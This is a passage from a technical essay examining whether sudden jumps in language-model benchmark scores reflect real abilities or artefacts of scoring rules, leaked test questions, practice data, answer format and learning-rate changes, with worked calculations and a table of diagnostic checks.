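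The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks for which many research groups had published results. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, scoring rule and model family by dividing the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence. In a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand, only four did. Exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit if the correct option has the highest probability, accounted for over 92% of those cases.

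The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks used those two rules. If nearly all did, nearly all emergent cases would fall under them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues made a more direct comparison using the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which these models showed emergence under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also point out the risk of chance findings, since 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten model families give almost 90,000 combinations in which someone might notice a jump.

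The third test was designed to produce apparent emergence in vision models, where nobody had reported it. Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average reconstruction error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the score was instead the number of images with error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but seemed to jump when they had to get several in a row right.

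These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce an apparent jump, but not that one produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Is exact correctness what matters?

Wei replies that exact correctness is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would reveal little about whether the model can add.

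The reply is right about usefulness. A model that gets 11% of ten-digit sums correct is useless as a calculator, and one that gets 60% is much more useful, regardless of how p changed in between. But the reply does not explain why the score jumped. A developer choosing a checkpoint to release may reasonably look only at exact match, while someone who wants to know whether the model reorganised itself also needs the per-token probabilities.

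Wei also defends the claim that emergence is unpredictable. In small models, the loss on the correct answers improved while scores stayed near chance, but researchers could not use this improvement to predict the later rise. Wei leaves open whether a smooth measure could predict it. One difficulty is that the score p^L can be sensitive to small errors in p. At p = 0.93 and L = 10, its slope is 5.2, so an error of only 0.02 in the forecast of p shifts the predicted score by about 10 points.

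Finally, Wei points to BIG-Bench tasks on which performance still jumps under rules that award partial credit. But scores can change sharply even under these rules. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, gives zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a related rule called ROUGE-L-Sum both fell steeply when the error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.1. Wei's other example is harder to dismiss. On a task that asks for words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink, which neither a threshold nor compounding explains.

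### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

The first premise of the 2023 argument is its weakest, because a smooth average loss does not guarantee that p rises smoothly on a given task. Researchers have to measure whether it does.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models with a continuous rule. They divided the probability the model gave the correct option by the total it gave all the options, then squared the difference between that share and 1. The jump on a set of Persian questions became a smooth curve, but the sharp rise remained on MMLU and on an arithmetic test.

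They then divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, using the results of the smaller models. On the easiest questions, performance improved with model size, got worse and then improved again. On the hardest, it declined and then recovered. These trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall score flat. The sharp rise began at about the size where performance on the easy questions started to improve again. A jump in a continuous score can therefore come from combining groups of questions with different trends.

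One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse for a while. It asks which way, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no negation. These models had presumably learned some physics but did not account for the "doesn't".

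Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast the jump. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged the extrapolations and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, their forecast was closer to the actual rise than a standard S-shaped fit. This partly answers Wei's open question, but the test was not blind, because they chose the form of the curves after seeing the shapes they had to fit.

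Evidence from within single training runs is more relevant to a jump between checkpoints. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of points in five-dimensional space. In each sequence, a fixed random matrix turned each point into the next. They cut several sequences into pieces, labelled each piece by its sequence and mixed the pieces together. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the right sequence. They scored predictions by squared error, which has no threshold.

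The error on the first point after a repeated label stayed high for most of the early training and then dropped sharply. This happened after about 15 million training examples when the model had seen one sequence, and after about 25 million when it had to choose among five. Under the same scoring rule, its predictions for a single uninterrupted sequence improved gradually. A rule that yields a smooth curve for one skill and an abrupt curve for another in the same run cannot be the whole cause of the abruptness. (The researchers plotted medians, and a median can itself leap when the share of solved cases passes one half, so average errors would make a stricter test.)

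Daniels and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. They gave its checkpoints two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, with the languages labelled only "X" and "Y", and asked for a third. Success on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 steps, while success on the second was better and improved more gradually. Compounding over many tokens cannot explain a jump on a single token. When the labels were "English" and "Spanish", the gap between the two tokens disappeared, which suggests that the model could already begin a translation but had not been able to infer from the examples that it should.

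The clearest case comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes between 14 and 410 million weights. In each task the model had to supply one token, such as the next number in a repeated list. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This measurement did not involve exact match over several tokens or a choice between options. The timing of the jump varied with the random seed, but the models did not later go back to a wrong answer.

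Even a graph of probability can show a jump when the underlying change is steady. When a model is choosing between two tokens, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the difference between the raw scores that the network gives them. As z rises steadily from −3 to 3, p goes from 0.05 to 0.95 but rises fastest in the middle, so the graph shows a plateau, a steep climb and another plateau. Plotting ln p helps to distinguish steady progress from a sudden change, because it shows growth in small probabilities. A rise in p from 0.001 to 0.01 is invisible on an ordinary graph but lowers the loss by 2.3 nats. If ln p climbs steadily during the flat stretch, the model was already making progress, whereas if ln p stays flat until the jump, something changed at that point.

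### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* keeps the idea of emergence but defines it by a model's loss instead of its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on 12 tasks.

On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then began to rise. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In their formula, performance above chance is zero while the loss L is above a threshold η, and follows some function f(L) below it.

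To check whether the scoring rule had created the threshold, they also measured the average probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. It stayed flat and then turned upwards at the same loss. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this was misleading because a model can improve its score towards 0.75 just by giving up unfounded confidence. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one that is completely confident in a random option averages 1.5. At losses above the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. Likewise, the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA show progress on the task only where they beat uniform guessing.

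These results support a change in trend more than a sudden jump. Scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, though the threshold makes that rise hard to predict from earlier checkpoints. Du and colleagues did not report a continuous score for GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could have hidden earlier progress. Differences in training on the task may also play a role, since some emergence disappears once every model has had the same amount of it.

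Daniels and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their artificial task, using four model sizes. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer examples, but at similar losses. Error on the first point after a repeated label dropped at a held-out loss of around 0.065, and error on the second point dropped at slightly more than 0.1. In one version of the test, the smallest model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

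The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the models that Du and colleagues trained, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. A different project would have to find its own threshold. The account also doesn't describe what happens inside the model at the threshold.

### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

If progress is smooth beneath the scores, it should be possible to predict them, yet a year after the mirage paper, forecasts of multiple-choice results were still poor. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the mirage paper, traced the problem to the incorrect answer options.

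They examined five families of models on 12 benchmarks, including intermediate checkpoints from several families. For each question, they measured the correlation between the score and training compute at each stage of the calculation that leads to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Dividing that option's probability by the total for all the options reduced the share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

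The problem came from comparing the correct option with particular wrong ones. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 0.5, it gets it wrong. The model is certain to be right only when the correct option has more than half of the total probability. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only when one of them has a probability close to or above that of the correct option.

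Larger models generally gave more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by orders of magnitude. The Brier score, proposed as a remedy in 2023, removes the threshold but still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so it can be continuous and still be hard to predict.

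### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 argument is still influential. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on models that plan and act, describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, and repeats the claim that the underlying measures follow a smooth power law. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps, but not those in which continuous scores, losses on single examples or internal representations change sharply during a single training run. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms.

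The evidence now favours this middle position. The rescored arithmetic results show that some famous jumps depended on the scoring rule, and the Pythia results show that others do not. Researchers still need to look at the probabilities behind a new jump to classify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks, such as separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

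Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose defining emergence without reference to performance. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This definition does not depend on a scoring rule, but it does not address whether an ability arrived suddenly.

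### What a scoring rule can do to a spike

A scoring rule can explain a spike only if it produces the fall as well as the rise. Raising p to the power L cannot produce a fall by itself, because p^L increases whenever p does. If the probability of every correct token only rises during training, the expected exact-match score of sampled answers also only rises.

Exact match can magnify a small, temporary change in per-token accuracy, p. Suppose p goes from 0.90 to 0.93 and back to 0.90 at three successive checkpoints. On ten-token answers, the score goes from 35% to 48% and back to 35%, so a 3-point change in p becomes a 13-point change in the score. The effect is stronger for long answers when p is close to 1. With 50 tokens, a change in p from 0.98 to 0.99 and back moves the score from 36% to 61% and back.

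Solving the formula for p gives p = A^(1/L), where A is the exact-match score. Take a test with ten-token answers on which the score rises from 30% to 62% and then drops to 31%. If all questions are about equally hard, p must have gone from 0.887 to 0.953 and back to 0.889. The error rate per token therefore fell from 11% to 5% and then returned to about 11%. Exact match made this change look bigger, but something else must have caused it. Exact match can magnify a change in p by at most a factor of L, because the slope of p^L is never greater than L. A 32-point jump on ten-token answers therefore requires p to change by at least 3.2 points.

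Average p can rise while the exact-match score falls. For example, a model might be tested on two questions with ten-token answers, with p = 1 on one and 0.6 on the other at the first checkpoint, and 0.85 on both at the second. Average p rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and average loss falls from 0.26 to 0.16 nats, but the expected exact-match score drops from 50% to 20%, because the model now usually gets the first question wrong and still usually gets the second wrong. A rise in average p therefore does not prove that a fall in exact match is an artefact.

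On multiple-choice questions, a spike can appear even while the probability of the correct answer rises at every step:

| Checkpoint | Correct option | Wrong options | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.20 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.40, 0.14, 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |

At the third checkpoint, the model is still at least as likely to give the correct answer, but one wrong option has gained probability from the other two wrong options and is now more probable than the correct one. Similarly, when the model writes its answers under greedy decoding, a wrong token can become the most probable even though the correct token's probability has risen. The rule that exact match cannot fall while p rises therefore holds only for sampled answers.

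A single question like this hardly affects a benchmark's score. For the whole score to spike, many questions would have to change in the same way at about the same time, for example because the model began to favour one letter or a common type of wrong answer, such as one that ignores a negation. Either change would be visible in the saved probabilities. If the correct options keep gaining probability while accuracy falls, the relevant measure is the gap between each correct option and the most probable wrong one. If the correct options lose probability on most of the questions the model had got right, the fall is not an artefact of scoring only the top option.

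## Did the training data or the answer format cause it?

A jump that remains under a continuous scoring rule can still come from what the model has just trained on. If the last few billion tokens included the test questions, the probabilities of their answers rise along with the score. Training on similar questions, or on text that teaches the answer format used in the test, can also raise the score. Leaked questions usually produce a temporary gain limited to those questions, while training on similar questions can produce a lasting gain that carries over to new ones.

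### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is the best-documented cause of a spike. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) produced such spikes deliberately. They resumed training OLMo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, from an intermediate checkpoint and added four copies of every question from four benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and WinoGrande (deciding which noun fits a gap in a sentence).

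Accuracy rose by 17 points on average after the leak. The researchers then continued with ordinary data for 25,000 steps, 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. By then the scores on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande did not differ significantly from those before the leak, while HellaSwag and PIQA were still about 2 points higher. A version with about a billion weights followed nearly the same curve, but OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many weights, needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much.

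If the gain from the leak had shrunk by the same proportion at every step, it would have halved about every 8,500 steps and lost only 8% in the first 1,000. Forgetting is probably faster at first, and its speed depends on the model and the training settings. Even so, if a model like this one gained 30 points and returned to its old score within 1,000 steps, it would be hard to explain the jump as a leak that the model then forgot.

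Bordt and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch to see what determines the size of the gain. They kept 10,000 benchmark questions out of the training data and inserted others between 4 and 144 times, so the difference in accuracy between the groups measured the effect of the leak. After training on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million weights and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Additional ordinary data reduced the effect. With 12 copies spread through training, the smaller model gained 18 points when it trained on about 5 billion tokens, but showed no detectable gain when it trained on about 37 billion.

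Even a small leak of test questions into the training data can raise a model's score. One copy of 10,000 questions is about 500,000 tokens, or 0.003% of the training data for a model with 774 million weights. The researchers estimate from the effect of four copies that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. A leak that small would not visibly change the average loss.

### How a model forgets them

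Later updates change the same weights that stored the leaked answers. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of γ and a decay setting of λ, the optimiser multiplies each weight by 1 − γλ and then adds the new update. The fraction of an old update that remains is the product of these factors over all the steps since. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of each weight, so half of an old update is left after about 23,000 steps.

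Bordt and colleagues continued training a contaminated model with four weight decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget sooner, but at every setting its advantage on the leaked questions shrank faster than the product predicts. It also forgot without any weight decay, so the later updates must themselves overwrite what the model had stored.

Training on new data helps remove the advantage that a leak gives. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the advantage levelled off above zero instead of vanishing. A run that makes many passes over a small dataset may therefore retain the advantage for longer. Questions whose copies were spread evenly through training also had a larger advantage than those whose copies fell mostly at the beginning or the end, so a scattered leak is more likely to inflate the score throughout the run than to cause a spike.

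### Traces that remain

How completely a model forgets is less certain. In the experiment on a model with 124 million weights, Bordt and colleagues found no remaining difference in accuracy after about 12 billion further tokens, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the test on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Forgetting was again substantial, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after about 150 billion further tokens.

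Bordt and Pawelczyk describe this as agreeing with the earlier study, although that study reported complete forgetting. The remaining effect may not be due to memory. Questions with four copies also kept a significant advantage, while those with 12 or 36 did not. If the copies were the cause, the questions with more copies should have kept an advantage too. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start, which could also affect the result for 144 copies.

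Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found traces of contamination that appeared only after a different kind of further training. They trained two copies of each of four open models, which had between 0.5 and 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In one copy's data, they scattered the GSM8K and MBPP test questions, repeated five times, through the first 2 billion tokens. That copy's scores spiked during the exposure, then fell until they were barely higher than the clean copy's.

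The researchers then applied post-training, which adapts a model to particular uses. They used two methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked solutions, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that earn the highest rewards. Neither method used test questions. Afterwards, the contaminated copy led by more than 2 points in all but one reported comparison, and by as much as 4 points for the smallest model.

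Each of these gaps is uncertain. The researchers' formula gives a 95% margin of up to 3.8 points either way for a difference on GSM8K, and that margin leaves out variation between seeds. Nearly all the gaps point in the same direction, which is better evidence that they are real than any single gap is. If they are real, a score can spike and return to its baseline while the model still retains some of the leaked information.

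To test whether the contaminated models had improved in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim paired each benchmark with a test of the same skill whose questions they had not leaked. They paired GSM8K with GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and MBPP with HumanEval. They subtracted the contaminated copy's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K. A large positive difference means that the lead is mostly confined to the leaked questions.

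After supervised fine-tuning, the lead grew on the leaked benchmarks but not on their unleaked counterparts, as expected if the model had memorised answers. After GRPO, it grew on both, though less on the counterparts. The researchers suggest that the leaked questions were also good practice, partly because they used the same prompt as the test. However, GSMPlus is an imperfect control because remembering the solution to an original question could help with the altered one.

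### Evidence of leaks in recent models

Researchers have found leaks on a much larger scale in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which are models that have not yet been post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

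Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (a science test) and 80% of GSM8K. After solving one HumanEval problem, it went on to the next four in their original order and copied the misspelling "examble" from the first of those four. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 7%.

The researchers also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The adjusted average is not an estimate of true ability because a model may be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 4%, which reflects the extent of the leak more than ERNIE's programming ability.

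These were finished models, so the results do not show when their scores rose, but the same method would work on checkpoints. If a model can recite test questions at the peak of a spike but not at the checkpoint before it, it almost certainly trained on those questions between the two checkpoints. A failure to recite proves less, since a few exposures might improve an answer without letting the model reproduce the whole question.

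### Practice on the kind of task tested

A model can improve greatly at a test without seeing any of its questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model on data of which 0.09% was artificial school-level mathematics problems. It scored 51.5% on new problems that took five steps to solve, compared with 5.8% for an otherwise similar model trained without the artificial problems. The training helped much less on problems of 11 steps, one more than the longest in training. The model scored 7.2% on these, compared with 4.6% for the other model and 4.3% for guessing.

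From late 2023, some developers began adding instructions and question-and-answer text to the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Others chose their data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) do not regard these practices as cheating, but they argue that differences in them distort comparisons between models, because two models with the same amount of training may have had very different preparation for a test.

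They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, using the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Scores stay at chance until log C reaches c, then rise with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

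Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for differences in training data by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. They trained each model for three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage of the newer models then shrank to 0.5 points on both tests. Most of the change came from improvement in the older models, some of which had scored at chance and gained more than 10 points.

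As a check, the researchers created the same kind of advantage deliberately. They fine-tuned a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the task data, and these copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then received the same further fine-tuning, the differences fell to 0.6 points, so giving models the same training on a task can remove an advantage that came from earlier training on it.

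Practice questions also changed when abilities appeared to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After 64,000 practice questions, that point moved to about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the model with 410 million weights. A straight-line fit against the logarithm of training compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The scoring rule had not changed, and the sharp rise on MMLU had persisted under the Brier score. Much of this emergence therefore reflected how much practice a model needed before its knowledge showed in the test.

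### What equal fine-tuning might hide

Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may both prepare a model for a test and teach it mathematics. Two models that score the same after this training may not have been equally good before it. Someone who needs a model to solve problems without further training would still have reason to prefer the one that was better before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also hide a real change when the jump is temporary. Suppose a model really could solve a type of problem at the peak of a spike but had lost the ability by the next checkpoint. If a little fine-tuning restores the ability, both checkpoints will score alike afterwards, and the comparison won't show that it was lost. The amount of fine-tuning each checkpoint needs is then more informative than the final score.

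In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between models trained on leaked test questions and clean models. Fine-tuning can thus remove an advantage that comes from practice but increase one that comes from memorised answers. A gap that remains after fine-tuning doesn't prove a new ability unless the model also does better on questions that cannot have leaked.

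Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that equalising the models takes a lot of fine-tuning and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. But the data need not cover the same subject as the test. Fine-tuning on the questions for MMLU also removed the newer models' advantage on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge when the researchers presented those tests as lettered multiple choice.

### Letters or full answers

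That last result suggests that much of the advantage came from handling multiple choice. Evaluators commonly pose such questions to a base model in two ways. In letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model has to name the right letter. In cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. To avoid favouring short answers, evaluators often divide each answer's log-probability by its length.

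A question might ask what the Earth's core is mainly made of and offer the options (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz. A model that has learned to associate the core with iron can do well in cloze format. In letter format it must also connect "iron" with the letter B and produce that letter, which is unusual in ordinary text.

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU score in both letter and cloze formats during training. The letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then began to rise. The cloze score was above chance well before then, so the model already had some of the relevant knowledge. Later in training, the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. Someone who plotted only the letter score might have concluded that the model suddenly began to learn MMLU's 57 subjects at about 400 billion tokens.

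The delay varies between models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Gamayun Team, 2025) reports that SmolLM2's developers found the small model beat chance on letter-format MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens, long after its cloze score had levelled off. Practice with the format helps to explain such differences. OLMo-7B-0424 (also called OLMo 1.7), for example, had instruction data in its pretraining mixture.

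When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented MMLU in cloze format, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage in the usual cloze format, but they gained one about as large as on MMLU when the same questions had lettered answer choices. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain an advantage that depends on the format.

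Recall of facts about the world shows a similar pattern. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats. They counted a fact as retrievable if the probability of the correct answer, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, averaged above 0.6. They counted a format as acquired if at least a quarter of the facts were retrievable in it.

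| Format | Training step at which the model acquired it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Choosing among four numbered options | 99,000 |
| Choosing which of two options is *not* correct | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | after the main pretraining stage |

Success on ordinary multiple-choice questions came only about two checkpoints, or roughly 28,000 steps, after success on completion. Negated questions and true-or-false judgements took much longer. A researcher who tested only one of those two formats would have concluded that the model learned the same facts hundreds of thousands of steps later.

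However, learning a format did not always let the model use it to retrieve facts it already knew. Elhelo and colleagues examined cases in which the model had learned a format and could already retrieve a fact in a different one. In 48% of these cases, it still could not retrieve the fact in the learned format by the expected checkpoint. A jump in the letter-format score may therefore partly reflect a real change in how the model uses its knowledge, even when the cloze score is flat.

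A model can also lose command of a format. The researchers excluded 113 of 1,380 combinations of fact and format because the model had acquired the format earlier but no longer met the threshold at the checkpoint they needed. Some of these lapses may be noise around the threshold. But if a model did lose command of a format for a while, its score could fall sharply without any loss of knowledge.

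Neither format is right for every test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, averaged the scores of 22 finished models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Cloze format suits HellaSwag because the task is to choose a continuation, which is close to what a language model does in training. It works badly for questions with an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only when the model can see the other options. Because the formats suit different questions, a jump should be judged by how much the score changed in each format rather than by which format scores higher.

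The rule for reporting scores can also put a kink in the curve. The standard proposed by Gu and colleagues reports the better of the two scores. If the cloze score stays at 40% while the letter score climbs steadily from 25% to 60%, the reported score stays at 40% until the letter score passes it, then starts to rise, even though neither of the two underlying curves has a kink.

### A change of data late in pretraining

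Many developers change the data mixture towards the end of pretraining, adding more mathematics, code and text they consider high quality. The Gamayun Team did this twice with a multilingual model of 1.5 billion weights. It first raised the share of English tokens from about 37% to about 70% and cut the share of lower-quality web text from 64% to 16%. It then trained the model on a final 400 billion tokens with a larger share of science, code and synthetic text, and the model's benchmark scores improved, especially in mathematics.

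Such a gain can last because the new data continues until the end of the run. In the leak experiments, by contrast, the test questions appeared briefly and the model then trained on other text. A block of mathematics in the middle of a run could produce a lasting or a temporary gain, depending on what follows it. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's preliminary runs, performance in mathematics and programming dropped significantly when training continued on web text alone, even when the text included high-quality sources such as books.

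A jump after a change in the data mixture may also be the model catching up. The Gamayun Team trained a comparison model on more than 70% English from the start. The comparison model led on English benchmarks at first, but the main model caught up after the share of English in its data increased, and it kept its lead in other languages. The main model really did improve at English, but the timing depended more on the team's data schedule than on any threshold inside the model.

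The final stage of training usually lowers the learning rate as well as changing the data, and a lower learning rate can raise scores by itself. A developer can separate the two effects by starting a second run from the last checkpoint before the change, with the old data mixture and the same learning rates. If scores jump only in the run with the new data, the data is responsible. Without that comparison, the timing of the jump only suggests that the data caused it.

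### Four checks on the data and the format

The checks below distinguish the main possibilities, though none is decisive alone.

| Cause of the jump | Twin benchmark | Second answer format | Recent training data | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | little or no rise | uncertain | contains test questions | a gap may remain or widen |
| Practice on similar tasks | rises | rises if the model learned the subject | contains similar tasks | gap mostly closes |
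| Learning the answer format | rises if it uses that format | little or no rise | contains questions in that format | gap closes quickly |
| A new ability from another cause | rises | usually rises | nothing unusual | gap remains unless fine-tuning teaches the ability |

With a twin benchmark, the useful measure is how much more the score rises on the original test than on the twin between the same two checkpoints. Comparing the scores themselves can mislead, because the twin may be harder. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the coding model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of a set of programming tasks but 68.0% of modified versions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. These gaps could come from overfitting to the familiar tasks, harder modifications, or both.

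A twin test should also differ enough from the original that leaked answers to the original don't raise scores on the twin. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points. Newly written questions are the safest choice.

Testing the model in a second format can help show whether the answer format caused the jump. For multiple choice, researchers can run both letter and cloze versions at the checkpoints around the jump. If only the letter score changes, they can then test another subject in letter format. A simultaneous rise there would suggest that the model had learned to answer with letters. For tests with written answers, changing the prompt or the required layout serves the same purpose.

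If the developer recorded the order of the training data, they can start by searching the batches used between the last low-scoring checkpoint and the first high-scoring one. They should look for exact and near-exact copies of the test questions, and for a change in the share of similar tasks or lettered answers. Paraphrased and translated copies can also inflate scores, and a search for matching words may miss them.

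If a search of the training data finds copies of test questions, the researcher can compare the rise on those questions with the rise on the rest. The researcher can also calculate how many questions must have leaked for the leak alone to explain the rise. If a score rises from 30% to 62%, and the model already answered 30% of the leaked questions correctly, at least 46% of the test must have leaked, even if the model then answered all of those correctly. Finding copies of only a tenth of the questions therefore can't explain the whole rise.

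The checkpoints from before, at and after the peak should be fine-tuned briefly on the same task examples, in the same order, with no test questions among them. Testing each checkpoint after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples shows how quickly the low-scoring ones catch up. If 100 examples close the gap, the low-scoring checkpoints probably lacked little more than the answer format. If the gap persists after 10,000, on new questions as well as the original test, neither the format nor a small difference in practice explains it.

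## Did the optimiser cause it?

A jump that passes the checks on noise, scoring and data can still come from a change in the learning rate or recovery from unstable training.

### Why a lower learning rate lowers the loss

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss is ½hθ², so the minimum is at θ = 0 and h measures how steeply the loss curves. The optimiser estimates the slope from a random batch of text, so it sees hθ + ξ, where ξ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². With a learning rate of η, each step changes the weight to

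θ − η(hθ + ξ) = (1 − ηh)θ − ηξ.

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum, and the second knocks it about. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance V of the weight no longer changes:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², so V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

The average excess loss is ½hV = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)), or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. With h = σ = 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the excess from 0.026 to 0.0025, even though the weight was already centred on the minimum.

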